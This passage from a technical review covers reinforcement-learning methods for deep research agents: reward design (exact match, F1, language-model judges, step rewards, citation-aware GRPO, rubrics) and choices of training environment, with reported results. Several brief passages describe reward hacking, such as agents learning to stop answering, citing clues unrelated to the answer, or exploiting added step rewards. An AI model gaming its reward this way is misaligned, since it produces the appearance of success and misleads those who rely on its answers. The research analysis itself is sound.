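Each of these projects changed the questions, the model, the reward and the training algorithm at once, so it is hard to tell which changes helped. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) kept Search-R1's data and search engine the same and varied the prompt, the reward and the algorithm separately.

By then many developers had replaced exact match with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of words in the agent's answer that also appear in the stored answer, and recall R is the share of words in the stored answer that also appear in the agent's. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R). Exact match and F1 give the following rewards for the question about the perfume.

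| Agent's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 |
| Mississippi | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 |
| Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 0.44 |

Rewarding partial credit with F1 made training worse than rewarding exact match. The 7B model trained on F1 scored 0.391 on exact match and 0.471 on F1, while the one trained on exact match scored 0.422 and 0.496. Partial credit should help a weak policy, which rarely produces a perfect answer to learn from, but F1 can also score a wrong city in the right state above a correct answer written as a full sentence.

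The F1 runs were prone to collapse. Xu and colleagues found that in these collapses the overall score consistently fell sharply because the agent stopped answering, while accuracy on the questions it did answer hardly changed. They argue that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the policy can settle into the simpler behavior of giving none.

This explanation seems right but incomplete, because exact match also gives zero in both cases and the same setup was stable under it. Answering can only raise the score under either reward, and it does so more often under F1. The equal zeros explain why the reward didn't correct the policy once it stopped answering, but not what started the change or why F1 made it more likely. One of the study's examples shows a model refusing to answer after training on exact match with a different prompt, so the weakness isn't specific to F1.

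To fix this, Xu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the F1 reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered. A wrong answer after a search still earned 0, while failing to answer now earned −0.1 after a search and −0.2 without one. Training became stable, and the 7B model reached 0.429 on exact match and 0.525 on F1. The penalty for not searching is crude because it also applies when the model already knows the answer.

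The prompt mattered at least as much. In some runs, Search-R1's instruction to reason before every action led the model to produce more and more empty or repetitive reasoning blocks until training collapsed. In the ten steps before one such collapse, the number of blocks correlated with reward at 0.43, compared with about zero in a stable run. Training had apparently kept reinforcing an accidental association between the two. Dropping the instruction raised the 7B model's score from 0.403 to 0.422.

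REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm tested, did best. It learns directly from each attempt's reward, without PPO's second network or GRPO's group comparison. It scored 0.437 and averaged 1.35 searches per question, while PPO scored 0.422 and averaged 1.97. GRPO scored 0.433, but its training often collapsed.

Together, the three changes gave a score of 0.442. That is 3.9 points above the 0.403 that Xu and colleagues got when they reran Search-R1, but only 1.1 points above the 0.431 that Jin and colleagues had reported, which Xu and colleagues could not reproduce. Two runs of the same recipe can differ by nearly as much as the improvements under study. The repaired reward added little to the final score, since REINFORCE with plain exact match scored only half a point lower.

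### A language model to check the answer

Wan and colleagues also studied which design choices matter, but they replaced the word-matching rule instead of repairing it. They started with a 7B agent that used live web search and was trained with GRPO and the F1 reward, and changed one thing at a time. They tested the agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, and used Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to grade the answers.

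The first change was to let a cheaper model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, decide during training whether an answer was correct. The judge sees the stored answer, so it only has to recognise whether two phrases mean the same thing. Wan and colleagues found that this worked much better than the F1 reward. The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, because the training judge and the test judge come from the same family and agreed on 97.6% of answers. However, an agent has little opportunity to flatter a judge that compares two short phrases, and a manual check of 100 verdicts found strong agreement with the test judge.

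The second change was to replace GRPO with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, a success gets 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and a failure gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67. The agent learned more from the same number of attempts with RLOO. Wan and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's use of fresh rollouts from the current policy rather than to its simpler formula. They also filtered out faulty questions and adjusted the difficulty to suit the starting model. The last change required no training. It let the agent recover at test time from a badly formed tool call, which had previously ended the attempt.

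The four changes raised the average score from 61.4% to 71.1%. WebSailor, the best of the other 7B agents tested, averaged 66.8%. Scores on the easier benchmarks had little room to rise, and one fell slightly. The score on GAIA, a set of harder questions that need several steps and tools, rose from 26.2% to 49.2%. The BrowseComp score rose only from 1.9% to 6.2%, so the small model still did poorly on the hardest searches even with a better reward.

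In the same tests, Search-R1 answered 79% of the Natural Questions sample correctly according to the language-model judge, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 48% by exact match. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues used a small sample and removed faulty questions, but the gap is so large that many correct answers probably went unrewarded under exact match.

A better judge does not help if the stored answer is out of date. OpenAI encountered this problem on a test of facts about people, where its agent could lose marks for correctly naming more of a celebrity's children than the test set listed.

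### Short answers and long reports

Success on short answers carried over poorly to reports. Shao and colleagues, who built DR Tulu, tested three of these agents on four benchmarks of long-form answers. Search-R1-7B averaged 14.9, ASearcher-Web-7B 10.3 and Tongyi DeepResearch-30B 50.0. Developers did not build these agents to write cited reports, and missing citations lowered their scores, so the low scores don't mean that the agents searched badly.

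ASearcher beat Search-R1 on short answers in the tests by Wan and colleagues but lost to it on reports here, so better training on short answers does not reliably produce better reports. Tongyi DeepResearch did far better than either, but it is a larger model with much more preparation, and the Tongyi DeepResearch Team designed it to finish by writing an in-depth report.

Part of the problem comes from the reward. Under exact match, an agent that states Britney Spears's birthplace in a full sentence and cites a source gets no reward, while the two-word answer alone gets full reward. A language-model judge given the stored answer would accept the sentence, but it would give the same reward whether the citation was accurate, wrong or missing.

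## Training on the live web or on simulated search

During training, an agent learns only from the pages its search tool returns, so developers have to choose a search environment as well as a reward. They have three main options.

A *fixed corpus* is a stored collection of documents with its own search software, such as the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in Search-R1. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 2.86 million documents, nearly all abstracts of scientific papers, for training a report writer. On the *live web*, the agent sends its queries to a commercial search service and opens whatever pages exist that day. A *simulated search engine* is a language model that reads the agent's query and writes the search results. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *ZeroSearch*.

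The cost of training on the live web depends mostly on how long the agent searches. *LiteResearcher* trains its agent on a local copy of about 32 million web pages. In one example from the paper, the agent makes 35 searches and 47 page visits while attempting a BrowseComp question. At the commercial prices listed in the paper, those calls would cost between 6 and 20 cents. Made one after another, they would take about seven minutes on the live web and 13 seconds on the local copy. The full training run made 73.2 million calls, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000. The paper lists the local cost as zero, which excludes the cost of the servers.

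Simulation may not save money when searches are short. Sun and colleagues estimate that 64,000 searches, about one per rollout, would cost $586.70 through a commercial interface to Google, while the GPUs for their largest simulator would cost $70.80. But the cheapest search service in *LiteResearcher* charges $1 per thousand searches, or $64 for the same number. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids search fees during training by using preference optimisation on a fixed dataset, though someone still has to collect the data.

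| | Fixed corpus | Live web | Simulated search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per rollout | No search fees, but servers and storage | 0.1 to 0.9 cents with one search; 6 to 20 cents for the long attempt above | About 0.1 cents with one search |
| Reproducibility | High | Low | Moderate, since the model stays the same but its sampled results vary |
| Rate limits | The developer's own hardware | Limits set by search services and websites | The developer's own GPUs |
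| Changing pages | None, so facts go out of date | Constant | None, but the simulator's knowledge goes out of date |
| Leaked answers | Developers can delete pages that give answers away | The agent may find a published answer key | The simulator may know the answer in advance |
| Realism | Real text, limited coverage | Highest | Plausible text that may be false |

Developers can reduce some of these weaknesses. For example, after *LiteResearcher* writes a question from a page, it deletes that page from the corpus, so the agent has to find the fact elsewhere.

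### DeepResearcher on the live web

Zheng, Fu and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO directly on the live web in *DeepResearcher* (April 2025). They objected that training on a fixed corpus assumes the corpus contains the information for every question, whereas on the real web that information may be missing, outdated or scattered over several sites.

Each training step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 questions, with up to ten tool calls per rollout. Search services limit requests per second, and many websites block automated visitors or send them irrelevant text. Zheng and colleagues spread the requests over 50 servers and retried failed calls. They also stored search results, for seven days in their example, so a repeated query could return results up to a week old instead of requiring a new search.

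A separate reading agent handles long, noisy pages by splitting each one into segments and reading them in order. After each segment, it adds anything relevant to a short-term memory and decides whether to continue. If the first segments are mostly irrelevant, it can skip the rest. The main agent then receives the collected notes, which keeps its context short, but the reading agent may miss a fact near the end of a page.

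The reward was the F1 score, with −1 for a badly formatted attempt. The 80,000 training questions came from four public datasets. Zheng and colleagues removed any question that the untrained model answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts without searching, because the model could earn a reward from memory. They also removed questions whose answers change over time, such as who currently runs Apple. This keeps the stored answers valid but removes the questions for which live search is most useful.

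DeepResearcher's lead over the best corpus-trained agent on each test set was largest on Bamboogle, which partly requires sources beyond Wikipedia. A language-model judge marked 72.8% of DeepResearcher's answers correct, compared with 65.6% for R1-Searcher and 57.6% for Search-R1. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the 7.2-point lead over R1-Searcher amounts to nine answers. The agents also used different search tools. Search-R1 could search only a local copy of Wikipedia. Zheng and colleagues describe R1-Searcher's tool as limiting each query to Wikipedia and summarising the first three pages, while DeepResearcher chose its own pages from the whole web. An agent confined to Wikipedia would do badly on questions that need other sources, however it was trained.

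The fairest comparison with Search-R1 is on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, because both agents trained on these datasets. On samples of 512 questions, DeepResearcher led by 1.9 and 1.3 points according to the judge but trailed on F1. It led by much more on 2WikiMultiHopQA (66.6% to 47.9%), but only DeepResearcher trained on that dataset. Zheng and colleagues call live training "a fundamental requirement" for robust research skills. Their results show that live training works, but not that it is required, because they did not train the same agent on a fixed corpus.

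### ZeroSearch and its imitation of Google

A month later, Sun and colleagues made a closer comparison and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a language model has already learned a great deal from the web, so it can write plausible search results if it is trained to match their style.

The simulator's training data came from a model prompted to answer questions with a real search engine. Its queries and the documents that came back were saved, and a language model labelled each document useful if it contained enough information to answer its query, and noisy if it didn't. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught the simulator to write both kinds. Putting the word "useful" or "noisy" in the prompt determines which kind it writes, and each search returns five documents of about 30 words each.

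The simulator's prompt also includes the agent's original question and the correct answer, to cover gaps in the simulator's knowledge. As a result, even a poor query may return the answer, which weakens the training signal for writing good ones. The text around the answer can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the agent searches for the runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France. The useful results correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but put Geraint Thomas, who won, third.

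Training becomes harder as noisy results become more common. At step i of m, the probability of noisy results is

start + (end − start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3.

For the 7B models, the probability of an unhelpful search result rises from 0 at the start of training to about 10% after a quarter, 25% at the halfway point, 46% after three quarters, and 75% at the end. The agent can therefore learn the format and the basic use of search while the results are good, before it has to cope with unhelpful ones.

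Sun and colleagues also trained the same models on the same questions with real Google results, again using Search-R1's method and the F1 reward. All agents used Google in the test. The 7B base model averaged 40.9% exact matches over seven test sets after simulated training and 39.5% after training with Google. Across six models, simulated training led to scores 0.5 to 3.6 points higher. Differences this small could partly come from chance, but there was no sign that simulated training reduced accuracy.

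The policy scored higher when the simulator was larger or fine-tuned. With a 3B base model as the policy, training against fine-tuned simulators gave an average score of 30.5% with a 3B simulator, 33.5% with a 7B and 34.5% with a 14B. A 14B simulator without fine-tuning gave 31.5%. Training with Google search gave 32.8%.

Sun and colleagues credit part of the success to the gradual increase in difficulty, because a run with a constant 50% share of noisy results scored only 32.6%. But in this model's gradual run, the share rose only from 0 to 25%, so the agent saw far less noise overall. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a gradual increase from the benefit of better search results.

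These questions were also short, and the simulator had the answers. For longer research tasks, it would have to generate many pages that agree with one another, and having one final answer would no longer be enough.

### How much is lost on the live web

Work from 2026 has tested larger and more consistent artificial environments. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built a fictional world of about 3,600 people, places and organisations, each with its own web page. Because the facts are fictional, the agent can't answer from memory. The researchers generated about 41,000 questions from the links between these entities, some needing up to twelve steps. They kept a link only if at least 5 of 15 test queries found the page it led to, so that every question had a findable answer.

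*ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions about images. The model searched a local copy of Wikipedia in training and Google in the test. Part of its reward depended on whether it searched when it lacked the knowledge to answer, even if the local corpus didn't contain the answer. The paper also trained a version with live search, so it is one of the few to measure directly what is lost by training on a local corpus.

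The table compares agents trained in artificial or stored environments with agents trained on the live web. The main benchmarks are GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch (xbench in the table), which both test multi-step search.

| Agent | Training environment | Result in live tests, relative to a live-trained agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulated Google | 0.5 to 3.6 points higher | Same models and questions |
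| ProMMSearchAgent | Local Wikipedia | 1.88% lower | Same model |
| ASearcher, local version | Fixed corpus | 12.6 points lower on GAIA, 11 higher on xbench | Two versions of the same agent |
| SearchGym | Fictional web pages | 3.9 points higher on GAIA, 17 higher on xbench | Different questions |
| LiteResearcher | Local copy of real pages | 7.4 points higher on GAIA, 8 higher on xbench | Different agents and questions |

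Yan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that local training reduces performance. Their live-trained model did slightly better, but local training was 13.1 times faster. For most developers that would be a good trade, since they could use the saved time to train on more questions or for longer. The study used stored image-search results in both training and testing, so the loss may be larger for agents that depend more on text search.

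Zhang and colleagues report ASearcher results that are harder to interpret. Live training raised the score on GAIA and lowered it on xbench by almost as much. The GAIA set has only 103 questions, and an agent gets credit if any of four attempts is correct, so a few lucky attempts can change the score. On the same questions, SearchGym leads the live-trained ASearcher by about four correct answers.

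SearchGym also did well with fewer searches, 3.7 per question compared with 5.9 for the live-trained ASearcher. Its reported lead of about 80% over Search-R1 and ZeroSearch with a small Llama model is much less convincing, because the figures for those two agents are almost identical to the exact-match scores published with ZeroSearch, while a more lenient language-model judge graded SearchGym's answers.

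*LiteResearcher* compares its agent with AgentCPM-Explore, which has the same number of parameters but was trained on the live web. Reinforcement learning added 15.7 points to LiteResearcher's GAIA score and 3.8 to AgentCPM-Explore's. AgentCPM-Explore's developers attributed much of the noise in their reward to unstable live tools. LiteResearcher's local environment probably helped, but its questions, starting examples and training schedule were also different.

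Agents trained on simulated and live search can develop different search habits that average scores don't show. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compares the two kinds of training on WideSearch, a search benchmark. Both agents learned to make fewer searches, going from 5 per task to about 3.5. The simulator was designed to leave details out of its search results, and the agent trained on it went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to opening 4. The live-trained agent went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search results often contained enough information. The simulator-trained agent scored higher, with an F1 of 50.3% compared with 45.6%. Developers can therefore use a simulator to teach careful reading, but they can also accidentally teach a habit that wastes time on the real web.

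What an agent reads and how well it performs also depend on its tools. Shao and colleagues give DR Tulu one tool for Google searches and another for extracting text from a page, so a change in either alters what the agent reads. In SearchGym, the agent normally sees short search results and decides which pages to open. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that automatically received the full text of every result, and it scored 35.9% on GAIA, compared with 42.7% for the normal version. They think choosing pages makes the agent reason more carefully about its sources.

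### Which environment for which stage

According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, the team tested algorithms offline, then moved those that worked to the live web for the final training. They built the offline environment from the 2024 Wikipedia and wrote questions to fit it. This let them run fast experiments, since limits on search requests had slowed development and made early comparisons unreliable. The team warns of a "notable sim-to-real gap" but reports no measurement of it. Even on the live web, they put a layer between the agent and its tools, with stored results, automatic retries and a backup search service.

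This order makes sense for most projects. A fixed corpus is best for comparing rewards and algorithms, because changes in the web can't affect the score. If the corpus is large and varied enough, it can also support most of the training. The best example so far is LiteResearcher, which did all its reinforcement learning locally, for more than 700 steps, and reached 71.3% on GAIA with live search.

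Simulated search suits early training on short questions, especially when developers want to control how difficult or misleading the results are. ZeroSearch shows that such training can match training with real search on simple facts. Simulated search is a poor choice for training agents to write reports with citations, because a reward for accurate citations would have to check claims against pages that the simulator made up. The agent could earn full credit for faithfully citing a false result like the one about Geraint Thomas.

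The live web is most useful at the end of training, when the agent has to learn about blocked pages, recent facts and sites that no corpus includes. The strongest evidence for live training is ASearcher's result on GAIA, where the live-trained version scored 38.8% and the locally trained one 26.2%. The locally trained version did better on xbench, however, so it is hard to know how general that advantage is. An agent meant for the live web needs its final test there regardless of how it was trained, preferably on several days, because search results and pages change.

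## Rewarding single steps or only the final result

An agent usually earns a single reward for a long attempt, so GRPO gives the good and bad steps in that attempt the same update. Suppose an agent runs thirty searches and finds what it needs in four of them, but misreads one page at the end and answers wrongly. GRPO makes all thirty queries less likely, including the four good ones. Researchers call the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame *credit assignment*.

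A single reward for the whole attempt is right on average. A useless search appears about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so over enough attempts the updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel out. But trainers often compare only 5 to 16 attempts per question, and in a long attempt many steps share the credit or blame for a lucky or unlucky result. GRPO also gets no training signal from a question on which every attempt fails, even if some of the searches were good. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* cites these two problems as its reasons for rewarding single turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning, tool use and reading the result.

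One way to assign credit to single steps is to branch an attempt at each step and compare how the branches end. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes one such method, Tree-GRPO, which needs no reward beyond the one for the final answer. Other methods score each step directly.

### New evidence and repeated searches

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, reward a search for finding documents that the agent needs and has not yet seen. They started from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each combine several facts, and had GPT-4o write sub-questions, answers and search queries for every step. For each question they also know which documents contain the necessary facts. The reward for a search is its information gain minus a penalty for repetition:

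gain = average over the needed documents of max(cᵢ − mᵢ, 0)

penalty = share of the returned documents that an earlier search had already returned

Here cᵢ is the similarity between needed document i and the closest document in the current results, and mᵢ is the highest such similarity from any earlier search. Similarity depends on shared words, with rare words counting for more.

Suppose that a question needs two documents and each search returns three. The first search scores 0.8 for one needed document and 0.1 for the other, so its gain is 0.45, and it has no penalty. The second search raises the lower score from 0.1 to 0.7, for a gain of 0.30, but one of its three results is a repeat, which brings a penalty of 0.33. The search that completes the evidence therefore receives a net reward of −0.03, although it still shares in the later reward for a correct answer. Because only improvements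 count, the gains in one attempt can't add up to more than 1, however many times the agent searches.

Wang and colleagues compared this with PPO and GRPO runs that started from the same base models and rewarded only the F1 score of the final answer. Averaged over four sets of multi-step questions, the 3B model reached 29.4% exact match with step rewards, 17.9% with PPO and 21.3% with GRPO. For the 7B model the figures were 36.2%, 32.2% and 30.5%. Most of the 7B model's lead over PPO came from a single test set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, and on HotpotQA it was only 0.6 points. (The larger gains in the paper's abstract compare StepSearch with agents trained on other data.)

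It is less clear which part of the step reward improved the scores. The 3B model scored 29.8% with information gain alone and 19.0% with the repetition penalty alone. Removing the penalty cut the 7B model's score to 31.5%, slightly worse than removing both parts. Larger models may need different rewards, but single training runs vary enough that the difference could also be chance.

### How much a search raises the probability of the right answer

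StepSearch needs to know in advance which documents a good search should find. Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, need only the stored answer. After each turn, a frozen copy of the policy computes how probable the right answer has become, and the turn earns

α × [log p(right answer, after the turn) − log p(right answer, before the turn)],

where α sets the scale. The trainers refresh the frozen copy from time to time so that it stays close to the policy.

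For the earlier question about the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, the model might give "McComb, Mississippi" a probability of 0.1% at the start, 5% after a search that names Britney Spears, and 80% after a search for her birthplace. With α at 1, the two searches earn rewards of log 50 = 3.91 and log 16 = 2.77. The extra search for McComb's location, which might raise the probability to 84%, earns only 0.05. A search that returned a misleading page and lowered the probability would earn a negative reward.

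The logarithm gives a lot of credit to early clues. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes a related method, IGPO, that rewards a turn by the change in the probability itself, except for the last turn, which gets the ordinary reward for the final answer. Ignoring an adjustment for the answer's length, IGPO would give about 0.05 to the search that identifies the singer and 0.75 to the one that finds her birthplace. Neither scale is obviously right, since the agent needed both facts.

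Xie and colleagues show that their bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The changes in log-probability add up to the final value minus the starting value, and the calculation sets the final value to zero, the logarithm of a probability of 1. The total bonus for every attempt at the perfume question is therefore the same, log 1,000 = 6.91, whether the agent searches well, badly or not at all. Extra searches can move the bonus between turns but can't increase the total.

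This protection also limits what the bonus can do. Under the same conditions, the bonus shifts the total reward from any turn onward by an amount that depends only on what the agent had read before that turn, so the shift is the same whether the agent's next query is good or bad. If the theory held exactly, the bonus would improve training only by making it less noisy, for example by giving PPO's second network an easier quantity to predict. Xie and colleagues report more stable training, which fits this explanation.

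They trained every agent on the same questions with the same search engine. Over seven test sets, their 7B model averaged 41.7% exact match, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 28.5% for GRPO. Their 3B model averaged 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for PPO and 30.9% for GRPO. The 7B model gained 8 to 10 points over PPO on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, but at most 1.4 points on three sets of simpler questions. Better credit assignment could explain the difference, because a question that takes one search has few steps to divide credit among. Bamboogle doesn't fit this explanation, since its questions also require combining facts but the gain was only 1.4 points. However, it is a very small test set.

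The starting model can matter as much as the step reward. Jin and colleagues reported 43.1% for Search-R1 when they used plain PPO to train the base 7B model instead of the instruction-tuned one.

*IG-Search* (2026) also rewards information gain and applies the reward only to the tokens of the search query. A 3B model trained this way averaged 43.0%, 1.6 points above the strongest method that rewarded whole attempts, but each training step took about 6.4% longer. The model can still learn when every attempt fails, because some attempts will have come closer to the answer than others.

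All these rewards measure the model's confidence in an answer, so they can reward the model for finding a page that raises its confidence without supporting the answer. For example, a list of Mississippi towns might make "McComb" more likely without mentioning Britney Spears.

### Chains of cited evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (ACL, July 2026) checks the support directly, using a method called citation-aware GRPO (C-GRPO). Each synthetic training question hides several people, places or things behind vague clues. Before training, a language model splits each question into single factual statements, with placeholders for the hidden names. The test questions used to study the agents' evidence had about ten such statements on average.

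After an attempt, a judge gives credit for a statement if it passes three checks:

1. The final response names everything that the statement refers to.
2. The pages cited in the response support the statement.
3. The statement connects to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, so the agent can't score well by citing everything. In a manual check of ten attempts, the judge was right about 97.7% of the hidden names and 95.1% of the statements.

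If E is the share of statements that pass, divided by the highest share in the group of attempts, the reward is

R = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × E,

where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with the best evidence in the group earns 1, a right answer with half as much earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

C-GRPO evaluates intermediate findings but gives each attempt a single reward, so it isn't strictly a step reward and reinforces a wasted search in a well-supported attempt as much as a useful one. That single reward is still more informative than the outcome alone. When all attempts at a question succeed, outcome-only GRPO provides no learning signal, while C-GRPO can still favor the better-supported attempts. It may favor them too strongly, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. With rewards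 of 1, 0.85, 0.85 and 1, it penalizes the correct answers with thinner evidence as strongly as wrong answers in a group with half its answers wrong.

The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, including BrowseComp and GAIA. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the same SFT models, used the same 2,234 questions, and limited each attempt to 64,000 tokens. The tests allowed either 64,000 or 128,000 tokens.

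| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

Agents trained with GRPO, which used outcome rewards, did better than the starting model at the length used in training, but slightly worse when given more room to search. The training curves suggest that this is because GRPO agents made fewer and fewer tool calls and tended to settle on an answer that matched the last few clues without checking the others. Under C-GRPO, the number of calls fell at first and then kept rising. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents solved, GRPO reduced the number of statements that passed every check from 4.5 to 4.0, and C-GRPO raised it to 5.2. The best agent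 still documented only about half of what the questions required it to establish.

E-GRPO gives wrong attempts partial credit for the hidden names they found, with mixed results. An ablation of C-GRPO shows how such credit can hurt performance. When the 4B model could earn the evidence reward for wrong answers as well, its average score with 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6 to 27.1, below even outcome-only GRPO. If all four attempts at a question fail and only one has any supported statements, the rewards are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The wrong answer with the 0.3 reward then gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct answer would get under an outcome reward. Such cases are common early in training, when correct answers are rare.

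### Weights from a judge that reads the whole attempt

These methods all rely on a stored answer. Falck and colleagues assigned credit without one when they trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that tries to replicate figures from published papers. The judge that grades each attempt already reads its full record, so they also used the judge to estimate how much each turn mattered.

The judge gives turn k a weight u_k. Software then rescales the weights so that

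sum of u_k × n_k = sum of n_k,

where n_k is the number of tokens in turn k, and multiplies the advantage of every token in the turn by the new weight. Take an attempt with two turns, of 100 and 300 tokens, and raw weights of 3 and 1. The weighted sum is 3 × 100 + 1 × 300 = 600, but there are only 400 tokens. Multiplying both weights by 400/600 gives 2 and 0.67, and the weighted sum becomes 400. If the attempt has an advantage of +1, tokens in the short turn now get +2 and tokens in the long one +0.67. The rescaling redistributes the update without making it larger overall.

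If the attempt has an advantage of −1, the same weights give −2 and −0.67. The judge therefore has to give high weights to the steps that helped in a good attempt and to the steps that did harm in a bad one. The weights form a distribution and can't be negative, so the judge can ignore a mistake in a successful attempt but can't penalise it. Information gain can be negative, so it can penalise a mistake even when the attempt succeeds.

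In an ablation in Appendix B of the paper, Falck and colleagues continued training a late checkpoint of Faraday with and without the turn weights. The average reward kept rising with the weights but collapsed after 50 steps without them. In the run without the weights, the randomness of the model's output also spiked and then collapsed, and the gap between the version of the model producing attempts and the version being updated grew a hundredfold.

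The ablation is good evidence that the weights stabilised this run at this stage. It doesn't show that they were necessary from the start, since Faraday had already trained for 489 steps with equal credit for every turn. Falck and colleagues then introduced the weights and, at the same time, began averaging three verdicts from the judge instead of using one, so the main run can't separate the two effects. The paper also doesn't show that the judge identified the right turns. The judge gave more weight to early and middle turns and to those in which Faraday delegated work to a coding agent. Those may well be the important decisions, but a judge that always favoured such turns, whether or not they mattered, would produce the same pattern.

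### The case for rewarding only the result

Falck and colleagues note that Xie and colleagues had tried a similar idea, using a language-model judge to weight turns, with negative results. The formulations and tasks differ. Xie and colleagues' agents could search at most four times per question, whereas Faraday works for up to an hour and its judge can inspect and rerun the code. A judge may have more evidence to work with in the longer task. Still, only one of the two attempts succeeded, and its ablation measured stability rather than final accuracy.

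Cruder step rewards can hurt performance. Xie and colleagues also tested PPO with rules that rewarded each turn for a valid tool call, in some versions with a bonus if the retrieved text contained the right answer. Even with the better rule for each model size, agents scored lower than with plain PPO, by 7.8 points for the 7B model and 2.0 points for the 3B model. Training with the bonus often collapsed at 7B. However, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* reports that turn-level rewards made training faster, more stable and more accurate in its search experiments, so the details of the rule evidently matter.

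Each additional reward also gives the agent something else to exploit. StepSearch includes a bonus for queries that resemble the reference queries, and Wang and colleagues found that using this bonus without the step rewards could make the model incoherent and bring on collapse sooner. When *Chaining the Evidence* dropped the requirement that statements connect to the answer, agents learned to find things that matched isolated clues but were unrelated to the answer. *PiCA* (2026) warns that simply adding up step rewards may lead to reward hacking, and subtracts a penalty that starts at the third search and can grow with each further search. An outcome reward for a short answer avoids these particular problems and requires no step labels.

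A safer design lets the final result limit the step reward. C-GRPO does this by paying for evidence only when the answer is right. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) does it with the formula

advantage of a step = A + λ × |A| × s,

where A is the advantage of the whole attempt, s is the score of the step relative to others in the same attempt, and λ sets the strength. If λ is 0.5, a poor step with s = −0.6 in a successful attempt gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 instead of 1. A good step with s = +0.6 in a failed attempt gets −0.7 instead of −1, so the policy moves away from it less but doesn't move toward it. The drawback is that when every attempt fails, A is zero and the step scores disappear with it, which is the very case in which information gain is most useful.

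Step rewards have worked best on questions that need several searches, when the measure of progress is closely tied to the right answer. They can still help on hard benchmarks. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised an SFT model's average score on BrowseComp, GAIA and Frames by 2.4 points, while a step-level method raised the same model's score by 4.8. The model had under ten billion parameters. For questions that one search can answer, the added complexity hardly seems worthwhile.

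Long reports are harder to reward this way because they have no single right answer whose probability could rise or whose evidence a judge could trace. Some of what agents learn from short questions carries over to reports. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of report-writing tasks graded by a Gemini model, the 30B agent in *Chaining the Evidence* scored 39.3 after outcome-only training and 42.0 after C-GRPO, although neither version had trained on reports.

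## Late 2025: rubrics as the reward for long reports

A long report may explain the main finding correctly but overlook an important exception and cite the wrong source for one claim. A rubric lets a judge mark each of these points separately, and the marks are combined into a reward. OpenAI had already used rubrics for some of deep research's training tasks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., July 2025) gave a full account of how to train with rubrics, using medical and science questions that the model answered without searching.

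One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood). A language model wrote seven criteria from a reference answer. The two with the highest weights require the right formula and a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Others cover the steps of the calculation and the reason for correcting only part of the imbalance at first. The last describes the fault of failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast.

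### From a checklist to a reward

The simplest way to combine the marks is a weighted sum. In the version that Shao and colleagues later used for DR Tulu, a judge gives each criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights.

Faults have negative weights, so a mark of 1 on a fault means the report has that fault. A rubric might, for example, have three desired features and one fault.

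| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the main finding | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Covers an important exception | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gives an example | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confuses correlation with causation | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The sum is 2 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. Without the fault, the score would be 4/6. A report with the fault and none of the desired features would score −2/6.

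Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase each fault as something to avoid, give it a positive weight, and divide by the sum of all the weights. The report above then scores 4/8, and an empty report scores 2/8 because it avoids the fault. Standard GRPO computes the same advantages with either formula, because one score is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. The choice of formula matters if trainers add other rewards to the score.

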